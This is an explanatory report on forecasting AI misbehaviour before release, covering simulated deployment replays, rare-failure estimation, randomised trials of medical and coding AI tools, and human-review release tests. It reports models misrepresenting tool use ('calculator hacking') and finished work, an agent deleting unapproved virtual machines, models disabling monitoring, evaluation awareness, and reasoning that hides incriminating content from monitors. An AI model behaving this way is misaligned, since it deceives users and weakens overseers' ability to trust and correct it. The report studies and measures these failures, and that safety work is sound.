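The overall result depends heavily on a few common behaviours, because the scoring rule gives them the most weight. The assumption of no change scored better overall, but the simulation would have come out ahead if fabricated facts had been left out. Leaving out lying about tools would have made the simulation's deficit much larger. The test is therefore weak evidence in either direction, and it does not support the claim that simulation is generally better.

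OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates, measured on a logarithmic scale over 60 forecasts. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always about a hundred times as common as others, which makes a high correlation easier to get. For the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts alone, the paper's figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for using GPT-5.2's old rates as the forecast. The typical size of the errors is more informative. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might lead to a forecast of 15 or about 7.

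The main analysis uses GPT-5.4 forecasts that OpenAI revised after releasing the model. OpenAI registered the original forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release, and replaced them on 20 April after making the simulation more realistic. The team first looked at the results on 21 April, so it couldn't have fitted the forecasts to them. The original forecasts did no better against the assumption of no change, with a p-value of 0.64. The revised forecasts had a p-value of 0.20, which rose to 0.66 when the team corrected a GPT-5.2 rate it had miscopied in the simulation's favour.

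### Calculator hacking

The largest error concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues' automated audit found it when they later simulated that release, so OpenAI could have known about it in advance. It was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT that the researchers knew of during the period. Finding one fairly common behaviour is limited evidence that the audit would catch others.

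For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Anyone relying on the forecast would have expected the problem to nearly disappear, but its rate tripled. Calculator hacking is a mild form of dishonesty, but an equally large error in forecasting a more harmful behaviour could lead a developer to release a model it should have held back.

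### Where the errors come from

A forecast can fail because the test environment differs from the live product, or because people's conversations change between releases. To separate these causes, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay its own users' conversations after release. Let *r*(5.4 → 5.2) be the rate of misbehaviour when GPT-5.4 answers messages written to GPT-5.2, and let *r*(5.4) be its true rate in use. Then

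*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4 → 5.4)] × [*r*(5.4 → 5.4) / *r*(5.4)].

The first bracket measures the effect of the change in conversations. The second measures the effect of the test environment, since the model and the conversations are the same on both sides. The two errors can partly cancel.

The test environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the sampling software used in the test and in the live product, which OpenAI has since fixed. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a test environment but can't control what users ask.

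Conversations also change while a model is in use. For the typical category, rates varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Some of that variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions, but it still suggests that a developer should replay its most recent conversations. The study drew on conversations from a longer period.

### Can the model tell that it is a replay?

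Replays should also reduce evaluation awareness, which can make a model behave better in tests than in use. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records came from real use or from a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of records from each group of traditional tests. Many of the traditional tests were recognisable from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

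The researchers also checked whether GPT-5.2's reasoning before it answers showed signs that it knew it was being tested. The model mentioned being tested for alignment in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of replays and 26.8% of tests designed to reveal scheming. It reasoned about oversight more generally in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.076% of replays and 61.9% of the scheming tests. A model might recognise a test without mentioning it, but these results are good evidence that replays look much more like ordinary use than the scheming tests do. The results apply to ordinary chat, where the candidate model writes only one reply.

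### Agents that use tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder because its actions have consequences. If the retailer let a candidate agent replay last month's returns with the live payment tool, customers might get refunds twice. If the retailer disconnected the tool, the agent would behave differently than it would in use.

OpenAI's solution is to have another language model simulate the tools' responses. OpenAI tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. The simulator had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. A second model then compared each simulated run with the real one and judged which was real. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked the extra information, and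 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of it, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

The researchers had tuned both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, so the 49.5% shows only that this judge could no longer find a difference. They also used only tasks whose complete code they had. A refund agent should be easier to simulate than a coding agent, since it has a few tools and one database. The retailer could supply a copy of the order database from the day of each conversation.

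### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has since included such forecasts in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) called the method experimental and acknowledged significant biases in some estimates. In July, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) stated that OpenAI had changed its simulation too much to check the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly. OpenAI had predicted about 56 harassment violations per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.5. It predicted 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, but found no significant change in harassment between the two models. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from the change in measurement. OpenAI promised to prioritize checking its forecasts in future cards.

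The July card compares simulations of the old and new models so that errors common to both cancel out. It predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that poor responses about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. It also predicted that Sol would misrepresent finished work about 30% less often. No calculator hacking appeared in the simulation. OpenAI counted a change as significant if the p-value was below 0.1, without correcting for the number of comparisons. With about 20 categories, chance alone could produce up to two such changes.

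OpenAI had GPT-5.5 replay its own conversations to show how realistic the simulation was. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as deception. These figures measure only the test environment and exclude any change in what people ask after release.

OpenAI has partly checked the simulation's predictions for coding agents. The simulation predicted that seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting data without approval or disabling monitoring, would be more frequent with Sol, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when its own staff used the model. In one case, a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking and may have destroyed unsaved work. The check was easier than a true forecast because some of the replayed tasks came from staff already using an early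 version of Sol. OpenAI judged the absolute rates low enough for release, but advised users to supervise the model on long coding tasks.

In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra also did better on the card's other alignment tests, but the card adds that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. Since OpenAI's monitors read that reasoning, some of the drop in flags could be due to misbehaviour they missed.

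### Replays by outsiders

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with users who got free access to ChatGPT models in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with each of three GPT-5-series models. Their estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing.

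*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. The replays reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one, although no WildChat user had talked to GPT-5.1. Outsiders rarely have access to the models' private reasoning, but working without it raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But for the six kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents, errors were about 37 times larger than for the others. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, so the sample contains little of the long, tool-heavy work that agents now do.

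Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model as the judge. The ranking closely matched one from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, for the 11 models that appeared in both. They warn that their judge might favour OpenAI's models. Using a different judge barely changed the order, but that judge was also an OpenAI model. An independent evaluator could test for this bias by repeating the ranking with judges from several companies and checking a sample of the judgements by hand.

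### What a replay leaves out

The study excluded conversations with file attachments, temporary chats, business accounts and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data. Its main forecasts also left out coding agents and companies that build products on OpenAI's models. People who opt out of data sharing may use ChatGPT for more sensitive matters, so the rates might not apply to them.

Each replay covers only one reply. If a candidate agent gives a customer a confusing answer, the replay ends before the customer misunderstands it and the agent makes things worse. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but that may not hold for tasks in which one mistake leads to another. A live test on a small share of users would include these later turns.

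Past logs don't contain uses that only the new model makes possible. If the retailer's old agent could only answer questions, customers had no reason to try to talk it into a refund. The old chats would be of little use for predicting what customers will try once the agent can issue refunds.

Another weakness is that OpenAI uses its own models to grade its models. Running the same grader before and after release can't reveal the failures it consistently misses. If it misses half of all lies both times, the forecast will look accurate, but the true rate will be twice the published one. People outside the company would need to label some conversations independently to detect this.

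Finally, OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. New kinds of misbehaviour are even harder to measure, because the audit has to detect them. The researchers calculated that the 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations could rule out only new kinds that occur in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies, assuming the audit catches anything that appears at least ten times.

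### Forecasting rarer failures

Some researchers try to estimate the rates of failures too rare to appear in a test. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that gets a safe answer in one test may still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful one.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the riskiest prompts in a small test to predict how risky the worst prompt in a much larger set will be. They estimate each prompt's probability *p* of producing the harmful behaviour and convert it to a score, −log(−log *p*). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to predict rare floods, suggests that among the riskiest prompts this score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts:

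score of the riskiest prompt in *n* ≈ *c* + *d* log *n*.

The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores and extended it. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were that close, and about a third of the forecasts were too low.

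A factor of ten is a wide margin for a release decision, but a test that finds no failures gives no estimate. The line is fitted to only ten scores, so an unusual test set can tilt it. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one harmful sentence, although a model could give the same information in many ways. The method also assumes that future prompts will resemble the tested ones, but real attackers change their approach when it fails. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested, so a forecast for billions of prompts would depend on the line staying straight far beyond that range.

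Estimating *p* by asking the same question thousands of times is expensive. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. They make this version by altering the model's internal activity so that it refuses less often. They then correct for the difference:

estimated *p* = (1/*k*) Σ *h*(*x*ᵢ) × *P*(*x*ᵢ)/*Q*(*x*ᵢ).

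Here *k* is the number of sampled answers, *h* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and *P* and *Q* are the probabilities that the real and unsafe models give that answer. Suppose 20% of the unsafe model's answers are harmful, and the real model is 2,000 times less likely to give each of them. The estimate is then 0.2/2,000, or 1 in 10,000.

The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Testing only one answer per prompt can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once. After 10,000 attempts at each, it had answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. Small changes in the wording of one request about spreading xenophobia also raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. A low estimate for one prompt is therefore poor evidence of how the model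 will respond when a customer words the same request differently.

Angell and colleagues also predicted the highest risk among prompts they had held back, but these were rewordings from the same pool of 309 requests, so the result is weak evidence that the method works on new subjects. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri report a larger reduction in rollouts. They blend a model with an unsafe version of it in different proportions, then extend the trend to the original model. They tested only one small model, and they measured how well the method identifies prompts that sometimes cause failures, which is easier than estimating how often those prompts cause them.

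These faster methods need access to the model's internals or to a less safe version of it, so the developer could use them but the retailer usually couldn't. They also estimate the risk of particular prompts, but a release decision needs the failure rate over everything people ask. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correcting for the bias. Angell and colleagues leave estimates for ordinary prompts to future work.

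## Do systems that pass tests help the people who use them?

Benchmarks, repeated runs and replays measure what a system does, but not whether people do better with it than without it. A refund agent could follow the policy in every test, and real customers could still get fewer of the refunds they are owed than they would without it, because they don't know which details to give the agent.

### Why effects need a comparison group

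Michigan Public (2026) reported on Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi who heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She credits an AI tool that double-checks her work with helping her catch a heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. She thinks she would have missed it on any other day. She may be right, but nobody can observe what she would have done without the tool. One case also can't show how often the tool raises false alarms or overlooks a sick child. To measure the tool's effect, researchers need to compare patients whose clinicians have it with similar patients whose clinicians don't.

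To test whether a system helps, researchers need to compare people who use it with people who don't, and the two groups have to be alike in other ways. Clinicians who choose to use a new tool may be more careful than those who ignore it, so their patients might do better anyway. In a randomised trial, researchers decide by chance who gets the system. Any other differences between the groups, such as age or skill, are then due to chance, and a statistician can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

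*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists some new ways that AI can spoil a trial. People in the control group may use a chatbot without permission, or the developer may update the model halfway through. Researchers can limit both problems by monitoring what people use and keeping the same model version throughout.

### Good advice that doesn't reach users

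A chatbot that can identify an illness from a written case may still be of little use to a patient. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this with 1,298 UK adults in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants each read up to two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to consult one of three language models or to use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

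The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table compares those results with how often each model mentioned a relevant condition when talking to a participant.

| Model | Right course of action, model alone | Relevant condition, model alone | Relevant condition mentioned to participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
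| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants using the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. For a release decision, the comparison with the control group matters more than the drop from the 95% the models scored alone, because the models alone received complete cases written by doctors, which no patient at home could provide.

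Users often left out symptoms. Of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, 16 began with an incomplete description, and the user added more later in only 7 of those. Users also struggled to choose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than if they had picked suggestions at random. The models made mistakes too. When two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

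Bean and colleagues also tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models mostly passed, but a model's score on a topic was largely unrelated to how well people did with that model on the matching scenario. In several cases, the model scored above 80% while its users' success rate was below 20%.

Simulated patients were not much better as a guide. When another language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of 300 conversations and chose the right action in 57.3%. The simulated patients were also far too predictable. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one. τ-bench's customers are simulated too, so a refund agent that does well on it may still fail with real people who forget to mention their second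 card.

The participants earned £2.25 each and only imagined their symptoms. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or panic and describe it worse. The models are also old, since the researchers collected their data between August and October 2024. They regard their results as a lower bound for newer models, but think it is unclear whether higher benchmark scores will mean better results with users.

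In October 2026, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* reported a trial offered to 5,960 US adults on the Google Health App. It compared two structured agents, which help people prepare for a medical appointment, with a chatbot that had minimal instructions. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to the patient, with similarly high safety, and the agents' users more often felt prepared. This suggests that developers can improve results by designing the conversation well, which fits the failures that Bean and colleagues found. But all three groups used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using any of them was better than using no chatbot. It also surveyed users right after the conversation, before anyone could know whether the appointment went better.

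An unrealistic test can also make a system look worse than it is. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) dispute a finding that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. They object that the original test forced the chatbot to pick one of four letters and stopped it from asking questions. They tested five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, with both this format and patient-style messages. But their experiment covered only 17 scenarios and had no human users, so it can't establish how well people would do with these models.

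### Showing that a system is no worse

Sometimes a new system only needs to match the old one. If the refund agent costs less than staff, the retailer may accept the same error rate. A trial that finds "no significant difference" doesn't establish that the error rates are the same, because a trial that is too small will nearly always produce that result, even when they differ.

A non-inferiority trial solves the problem with a margin, the largest loss that the researchers are willing to accept, which they fix in advance. The new system passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference stays within the margin. Suppose staff get 3% of refunds wrong, and the retailer would tolerate up to 4% from the agent. With an error rate of *p* and a margin of δ, the number of requests needed in each group is about

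*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*)/δ².

This gives roughly 4,600 requests per group, enough that an agent exactly as good as the staff would pass 80% of the time.

In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) used this design to study breast cancer screening in Sweden. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or one in which an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helped them detect cancers. The researchers wanted to know whether screening with AI would miss more cancers that then appeared between screening rounds. They set 20% as the largest acceptable increase in these interval cancers.

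The rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a reduction of 12%. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Because 1.18 is below the limit of 1.20, the AI-supported procedure narrowly passed. The interval also includes 1, so the trial didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers.

A trial this large was still imprecise because interval cancers are rare. The published rates imply about 82 cases with AI and 93 without. For a ratio based on *a* and *b* cases in groups of equal size, the confidence interval is roughly

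(*a*/*b*) × exp(±1.96√(1/*a* + 1/*b*)),

which nearly reproduces the published one. If the true reduction is 12%, researchers would need more than five times as many women for even a 50% chance of ruling out no effect.

The trial gave a clearer result for sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, which was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who correctly got an all-clear, was 98.5% in both groups, so AI did not add false alarms.

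Higher sensitivity doesn't necessarily benefit patients, however. The published rates imply that screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women with AI than without it (6.4 versus 5.0), while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, when they might have been harder to treat, but others might never have caused harm. In Medical Dialogues' *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening*, Kristina Lång, one of the researchers, calls for studies of later screening rounds and cost-effectiveness.

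The trial provides good evidence for using this system to save radiologists' time. It doesn't support removing the radiologists, because at least one still read every mammogram. The 20% margin reflects the researchers' value judgement that up to about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women would be acceptable.

### Fewer errors but no clear gain for patients

Njeri's tool, AI Consult, belongs to Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. It runs on GPT-4o and checks the clinician's notes during a visit, but the clinician makes every decision. A green mark means no concerns, yellow means advice the clinician can choose to read, and red means a warning the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

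*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, which is one fewer diagnostic error in about every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in about every 14. But when staff called patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, and the difference was not statistically significant.

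Penda and OpenAI employees carried out most of the study, and both organisations had an interest in a good result. The reviewers also judged care from the notes, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can make their care look better than it was.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), tested nearly the same tool with 9,691 patients, with treatment failure within 14 days as the main outcome. They randomised 103 clinical officers instead of individual patients, because clinicians could apply what they learned from the tool to patients they treated without it. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower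 to 8% higher.

The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably because the groups came from different mixes of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but 9% of the control group's. The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison, but it is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

As in the first study, experts rated the notes higher with AI. With it, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high, and those of an appropriate treatment plan 1.71 times. Patients didn't clearly benefit, for several possible reasons. Treatment seldom failed even without the tool, so there was little room for improvement. Clinicians also often disregarded some or all of the tool's advice. Experts judged the advice in 92% of 1,000 red alerts to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed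 it fully in only 20% of cases and partly in 57%. The notes may also have improved more than the care. The trial can't show how much each of these contributed.

Agweyu and colleagues set no non-inferiority margin, and they warn that the lack of a difference between the groups isn't evidence of equal safety. They estimate that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. Their abstract's conclusion that the assistance "was safe" is therefore stronger than the trial can support. Using the tool is still reasonable because it cost about 4 cents per patient while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents, and reviewers linked no serious harm to it. But a clinic that adopts it should expect better notes and perhaps a small benefit to patients.

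### Users' own impressions

In the first Penda study, every surveyed clinician who had the tool said it improved the care they gave, and 75% called the effect substantial. Surveys like this are cheap to run, but people can be badly wrong about whether a tool helps them.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial for METR with 16 programmers. The programmers listed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use it. Earlier studies had counted lines of code or completed changes, which AI can increase without getting more work done. By fixing the tasks first, the researchers could simply compare times:

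*S* = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1.

The programmers' tasks took 19% longer with AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts had also expected a reduction, with economists predicting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%. Two earlier experiments had found speedups of 56% and 21%, but on artificial tasks. In one, programmers built a very basic web server, a kind of program that probably appears many times in a model's training data.

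The slowdown was measured in a small group working on large, mature projects with strict standards, mostly using Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in time taken is 2% to 39%. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims. Neither the slowdown nor the gain in sensitivity in the mammography trial (p = 0.031) would meet that threshold.

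In August 2025, METR started a second trial with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time tasks took by 18% for the ten programmers who had also been in the first trial (confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new recruits (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase).

METR considers these estimates unreliable because programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do unaided. One participant finished none of the tasks for which the coin flip had ruled out AI. For example, if AI saved 10% of the time on the tasks people submitted and 60% on those they held back, and the held-back tasks made up a quarter of their work, the true saving would be 22.5%, but the trial would measure 10%. A cut in pay from $150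 to $50 an hour probably made people more selective too.

METR now thinks AI probably speeds programmers up more than it did in early 2025. It bases this partly on conversations with participants, whose own reports were wrong in the first trial, but the tools have improved so much that METR is very probably right. The 19% slowdown in that trial is a poor guide to current tools. The 39-point gap between what the programmers believed and what happened is still a good reason not to base a release on a satisfaction survey.

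### Are trials too slow?

AI developers often replace a model before a trial of it is published. PATH (2025), a global health organisation, announced the later Kenyan trial in March 2025, and *Nature Medicine* accepted the results in June 2026. By then, OpenAI had released GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI, scores on HealthBench, its benchmark for health conversations, had already doubled between GPT-4o and o3, a model from early 2025. Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a "temporal benchmark" rather than a fixed estimate of what the technology can do.

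Much of the delay comes after the trial, though. Bean and colleagues collected their data in under eight weeks but published it 16 months later. The Kenyan researchers enrolled their patients in 12 weeks. A Chinese trial, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, compared people using the DeepSeek chatbot with people using a search engine. Its sponsor, Huazhong University of Science and Technology, registered 6,360 participants and a running time of about nine weeks. A developer that runs a trial like these before a release can act on the results without waiting for a journal to publish them. But some outcomes take longer to measure, such as the number of cancers that appear in the two years after a screening.

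Evidence about one model may also apply to its successor. Penda designed AI Consult so that the underlying model could be replaced without changing the rest of the tool. A trial could then test the whole tool, and a quicker test could check that a new model isn't worse at anything. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* is stricter and treats each trial as evidence about one configuration. This caution seems right for conversations with the public. A newer model might prompt patients for the symptoms they leave out, or it might confuse them more with longer answers, and benchmark scores wouldn't show which. The practical answer is to repeat a short trial for each major version. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners for *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, which describes standard sets of tasks and versioned testing software that would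 make such repeats easier.

Another objection is that study participants differ from later users. Bean and colleagues' volunteers weren't ill, the Kenyan clinics were private, urban and unusually well run, and METR's study lost some of the keenest AI users. Developers can reduce this problem by recruiting the people they expect to serve. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, so that fewer people avoid tasks they must do without AI. A company that already has customers can randomise among them, as online businesses do when they compare two versions of a product.

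Bean and colleagues recommend testing medical chatbots with real users before any public release. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), which focuses on models that help people do harm, also recommends that developers run such studies. It calls for system cards to report how well people do alone, how well the AI does alone and how well they do together. These three figures would be just as useful for assessing beneficial uses, since they would reveal when a medical chatbot scores 95% alone but leaves its users no better off.

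Finally, withholding a useful system allows errors that it would have prevented. Korom and colleagues estimate that AI Consult would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda, or about 3,700 in two months. A two-month trial would still prevent about half of those errors, because half the clinicians would have the tool. The later trial found no clear benefit to patients, so withholding the tool may harm their health much less than one would expect from the number of errors.

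A simple calculation shows when the wait is worthwhile. Suppose a trial gives a system to half its users for *T* months, and the developer will replace the system after *M* months. If the system is good, the trial costs half of its benefits for *T* months. If it is bad, the trial prevents most of the harm. When a bad system would do as much harm each month as a good one would do good, and the trial reliably tells them apart, running it is better than releasing to everyone at once if the probability that the system is bad is more than

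*T*/(2*M*).

That is about 8% for a two-month trial of a system with a twelve-month life. It is 50% for a twelve-month trial of the same system, so the objection about speed is strong against long trials of short-lived systems. The formula leaves out the expense of running the trial, but also the value of anything the developer learns for the next version.

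## How much human review can make up for an unreliable system?

If the refund agent makes too many mistakes to work alone, the retailer can have clerks check some of the agent's decisions before any refund is paid. How much this helps depends on which decisions they check and how many of the mistakes they catch.

### Choosing which cases to check

Suppose the agent handles 100 requests and gets 80 right. It rates its confidence in each decision, and clerks review the 30 decisions with the lowest ratings. If those 30 contain 15 of the 20 errors, the agent is right on 65 of the other 70. If the clerks get 90% of their cases right, that adds 27 correct decisions, for a total of 92 out of 100.

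If the clerks had picked 30 cases at random, those cases would have contained only about six errors. The agent would have been right on 56 of the other 70, for a total of 83 right answers. The extra nine come from the agent's ability to identify its doubtful decisions.

Let *c* be the share of cases that nobody reviews, *a* the agent's accuracy on those cases and *h* the reviewers' accuracy on the rest. The reliability of the agent and its reviewers together is

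*R* = *ca* + (1 − *c*)*h*.

Reviewers help most where the agent is least reliable. The agent gets only half of its 30 least confident decisions right, so the clerks add 12 right answers by reviewing those, compared with three by reviewing a random sample of 30. If each review costs $2, an extra right answer costs $5 when clerks review the least confident decisions and $20 when they review a random sample.

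An *h* of 90% is more demanding than it sounds, because the clerks have to correct 12 of the 15 errors in the 30 decisions without getting any of the other 15 wrong. If they correct only half of the errors, the total falls to 87.5.

### Qualifying an agent with its reviewers

In *READY or Not*, researchers at Scale AI turn this arithmetic into a release test called READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment). Scale AI sells evaluation services, so it stands to gain if companies adopt such tests.

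READY has three phases. In the first, the agent works through a representative set of cases on its own, and the evaluators record its answers, its confidence and whether each answer was right. In the second, they use half of the cases to choose an oversight policy. They look for the policy π that solves

minimise *C*(π) over π in Π, subject to *R*(π) ≥ *Y*,

where Π is the set of policies the company would accept, *C* is the average cost per case and *Y* is the reliability target. In words, they pick the cheapest review rule that makes the agent and its reviewers reliable enough together. A company can add a limit on severe failures.

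The simplest rule accepts every answer with a confidence rating of at least τ and sends the rest to a person. If every review costs the same, the cheapest rule sends the fewest cases to review. Because the review comes after the agent has finished, the evaluators can try every value of τ on the same saved runs. A rule that let a person step in during a run would change what the agent did next, so testing it would require new runs or a simulation. The researchers haven't yet tested such rules.

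In the third phase, the evaluators freeze the rule and apply it to the other half of the cases. Suppose the rule accepts *n* of these *N* cases without review, and the agent is right on *k* of them. The evaluators calculate a one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson lower bound, *p*_L, which is the accuracy at which an agent would have only a 5% chance of getting *k* or more right:

P(*X* ≥ *k*) = 0.05, where *X* ~ Binomial(*n*, *p*_L).

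The policy qualifies if

(*n*/*N*)*p*_L + (1 − *n*/*N*)*h* ≥ *Y*.

For example, the rule for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 264 of 375 cases, and the model was right on about 221 of them, or 83.7%, with a lower bound of 79.5%. Using that lower bound, and with reviewers who are right 90% of the time, the combined accuracy is 0.704 × 0.795 + 0.296 × 0.90, or 82.6%, which is above a target of 76%. If a policy fails, the evaluators can't adjust it and retest it on the same cases.

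### Sixteen agents auditing patient records

The researchers tried READY on clinical audits. Each agent received a patient's record and a question, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It could answer yes, answer no, or say that the data were missing or the case was medically ambiguous. The study covered 16 systems and 750 cases.

GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the cases in the first half and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%, so a leaderboard would show them as tied. But to qualify at a 76% target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's confidence ratings better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Across the 16 systems, how well a system's ratings did this was almost unrelated to its accuracy.

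Some systems also gave ratings that were too coarse to be much use. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different values, and it reached the target only when every case went to a person. GLM-5.2 needed the least review, at 10.9%, but didn't qualify. Its estimated reliability was 76.2%, just above the target, but its lower bound was only 72.5%.

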